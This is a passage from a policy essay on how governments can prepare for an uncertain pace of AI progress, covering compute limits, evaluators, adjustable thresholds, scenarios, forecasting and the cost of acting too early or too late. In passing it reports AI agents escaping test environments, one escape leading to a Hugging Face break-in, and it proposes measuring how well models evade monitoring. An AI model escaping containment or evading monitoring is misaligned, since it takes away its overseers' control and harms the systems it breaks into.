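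Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Researchers would go on finding better training methods that their companies could not yet use, and capability would jump once they could. If those methods would have doubled time horizons every 131 days, time horizons could jump 2.6-fold after a six-month limit. Developers could achieve some of that gain during the limit through reinforcement learning, which it would not cover. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining methods, but they favour OpenAI's proposal even without that restriction, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect developers to find it easier to correct a weak standard than to agree on one from scratch.

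Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all four than loss alone. But officials would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted, and tests of finished models become too easy within a year or two.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions but would also restrict its safety research. They propose exempting some work, but would rather count harmless work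 as dangerous than miss dangerous work. This approach needs no forecast of capability, only an agreement on how much to slow progress and someone with access to the companies' computing records.

### Standing evaluators

A government can also employ people to keep measuring what AI can do. Britain set up what is now AISI in November 2023 without legal powers to demand access to models, so at first it relied on developers' agreement. Such measurement helped the NCSC change its advice quickly. Officials did not have to predict when AI could break into a company network, because colleagues had watched it happen.

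Evaluators still have to guess how hard to make their tests. AI broke into AISI's Zero Energy network much sooner than the institute had expected. An institute that underestimates the pace will keep building tests that the next model passes at once, and will learn little about how much harder a test the model could pass.

Governments also need to see models early. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A regulator that tests models only when a company is about to sell them would be months behind. It would also miss accidents during development, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

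Outsiders can work inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic, but the company may not let them publish what they find. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. The details that would best show outsiders how fast AI is improving may also help competitors improve it faster. Officials bound by secrecy could read the whole report, but the public would have to trust them.

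Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents in September. Figures that every company calculated in the same way would help governments more than a better forecast from any one company. Until a law requires companies to publish such figures, each can decide how much to disclose and when to stop.

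### Rules that officials can change

Legislators can let officials adjust a rule without passing another law. The US Commerce Department, for example, can change export controls without a vote in Congress. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection speed below the limit. In October 2023 the department dropped connection speed from its test, which brought the A800 under the restrictions.

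The revision was fast compared with legislation, but Chinese companies had a year to buy the modified chips, and officials could not undo those sales. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a later chip of the same kind.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission similar powers over its threshold but sets no timetable for using them. With a fixed review every six months, somebody would have to defend leaving the threshold unchanged. Such powers are politically risky because companies and courts may object when officials make large changes that no parliament approved. They are easier to defend when used to change a number in an annex than to introduce a new kind of ban.

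### Scenarios

Planners can also prepare for several futures without choosing between them. In October 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published five scenarios for 2030. Each combines different assumptions about the main uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is and how widely people use it. In one, powerful open models behave unpredictably and cause serious harm. In another, companies automate jobs quickly and face a public backlash. In the mildest, AI falls short of investors' expectations.

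Officials can then check each policy against every story. Installing software updates quickly helps in all five, so a government can do this without knowing which one will happen. A large retraining programme is essential in one but may be wasteful in another, so it is worth preparing but not yet funding in full.

The RAND researchers recommend this use of forecasts. Defence planners plan for a war before they agree on its probability, and plans for hard cases often work in easier ones too. The researchers warn against the temptation to plan for a comfortable future that merely seems likely. Scenarios make that easy, because a minister can read all five and fund the policies that suit the mildest. Scenarios also don't show which of them is coming true unless each has a trigger, such as a test result or a rise in unemployment.

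### Forecasting inside government

Governments have tried to produce better forecasts. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market where staff with security clearance traded forecasts of world events. The RAND researchers say that officials have generally used forecasts too little, partly because a forecast rarely shows what a decision would change. For example, a minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance does not learn whether a new law would reduce it to 10%.

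Legislators do use forecasts that answer their questions. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates what nearly every bill approved by a committee would cost compared with current law, and congressional procedure depends on these estimates. A forecasting unit for AI could similarly estimate, for example, how many successful cyberattacks a stricter deadline for software updates would prevent if time horizons doubled every 89 days, and how many if they doubled every 196 days.

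Such a unit should be careful about which quantities it forecasts. RAND rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates for human-level AI as weak ones. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The wording of the question can also shift the answer by ten to 15 years. A department that had planned around 2060 would have had to start again, although AI had not made 13 years' worth of progress in that year.

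Forecasts and briefings also need regular correction. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from a Brussels think tank, argues that sceptics underestimate how soon AI could transform society. Events since have mostly supported that, but the primer also cites an MIT study which reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more new materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data or findings. CFG had warned that details might become dated, and offered readers updated briefings. An official who kept only the original would now underestimate what AI can do and overestimate the evidence for one of its benefits. RAND thinks annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

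### What the American measures assume

The newest American measures mostly don't depend on forecasts of AI progress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require published safety procedures and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law bans a model because of its capabilities, and a company could meet these duties at any pace of progress.

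Both laws do contain an estimate in their definitions. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which assumes that the most capable models will need at least that much computing power. President Biden's administration had used the same figure in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released this year had used less, often far less, including models that advanced the frontier. The legal count includes later training. If it gives the same result, most of these models may fall outside the definition, even if a larger model brings Anthropic under the laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

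The White House accord sets deadlines that don't depend on any forecast of AI progress. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The first deadline is three months after signing, which suggests that officials expect fast progress. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will have to choose auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards.

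### Acting too late and acting too early

Much of the disagreement about readiness is about which mistake would do more harm. In a policy essay, OpenAI argues that legislators have a closing window to establish safeguards, and compares it to Brockman's "defenders window", the limited time in which defenders can use the best AI before attackers have it too. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that can improve itself without people less than a year away. RAND summarises the common argument for acting quickly, which is that a country unprepared for the arrival of very powerful AI may face chaotic regulation and dangerous systems without safeguards, and that everyone will see who failed to prepare.

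OpenAI has a commercial interest in some of this, since it sells the AI that defenders would buy. But Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause significantly set the company back against competitors. A company that only wanted to advertise would have had little reason to pause.

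Governments have also acted on forecasts that did not come true. In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and President Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports that some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease that can cause paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for making one decision both to produce the vaccine and to use it, without agreeing what evidence would change their minds. Stockpiling the vaccine and agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger its use would have cost much less.

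Narayanan and Kapoor fear mistakes of this kind with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, so a restriction meant to prevent a disaster could make one worse. Larsen and colleagues think waiting to impose limits is more dangerous, because developers do not yet know how to control much stronger systems and time gained now is valuable even if a limit later fails.

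A simple rule shows when this dispute depends on a forecast. Preparation is worthwhile if

p · L > C

where p is the chance that the danger arrives before the next opportunity to prepare, L is the damage that preparation would prevent, and C is its cost. The decision changes only when p crosses C/L. Suppose a hospital could spend £1 million on installing updates faster, and this would prevent £20 million of damage in an automated attack. It should spend the money if p is above 5%. The NCSC's assessment of 2025 put the chance of fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 at 25% to 35%. Even that forecast, which proved too low, was high enough to justify the work.

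The forecast matters much more for an expensive measure. If halting all training of larger models for a year cost half as much as the damage it would prevent, a government should do it only if the chance of very powerful AI within a few years were above 50%. Informed people put that chance anywhere from below 20% to above 80%, so a better forecast could reverse the decision. They also disagree about how large the damage would be, which better forecasts of the pace will not settle. Someone who includes human extinction in the damage will find almost any cost acceptable.

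Governments can limit the harm from misjudging the pace by separating preparation from action, which American officials failed to do in 1976. A parliament could pass a law this year allowing a regulator to stop a training run. The government could then train inspectors and leave the power unused until a trigger is met. Preparing would waste relatively little if progress stalled, and if progress continued it would save most of the 22 months that New York needed.

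### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could test proposed triggers on past models and incidents, working out which models each threshold would have stopped, how much warning it would have given before a known incident, and how often it would have stopped a harmless model. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a small test of this kind, in which loss did badly as a measure. Nobody has published a similar comparison for all the measures that Kaplan, RAND, and Westover and Sheffield propose.

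Governments could also record when they learned of each surprise, when they decided what to do and when they acted. If most of the delay comes before officials learn of a surprise, better forecasts and evaluators would help. If most comes afterwards, as American security practitioners suspect, the money should go to legal powers and staff. The NCSC's 18 days are encouraging, but they measure only how fast an agency can publish advice. A better test would be how long hospitals and water companies take to follow it.

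An experiment could compare the two approaches more directly. Officials would take part in a simulated crisis in which AI improves at a pace the organisers have chosen. Some would receive an accurate forecast, some a set of triggers with agreed actions, and some both. The organisers would then compare how soon each group acted and how much it spent on dangers that never arrived. Repeating the exercise with a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two would show how accurate a forecast officials need.

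Real evidence will start to arrive in January 2027. California's first review of its definitions is due by 1 January and will show whether officials notice when a threshold is out of date. The accord's minimum standards are due on 31 January. The first audit reports will follow, and will show how much of the auditors' evidence companies allow them to publish.
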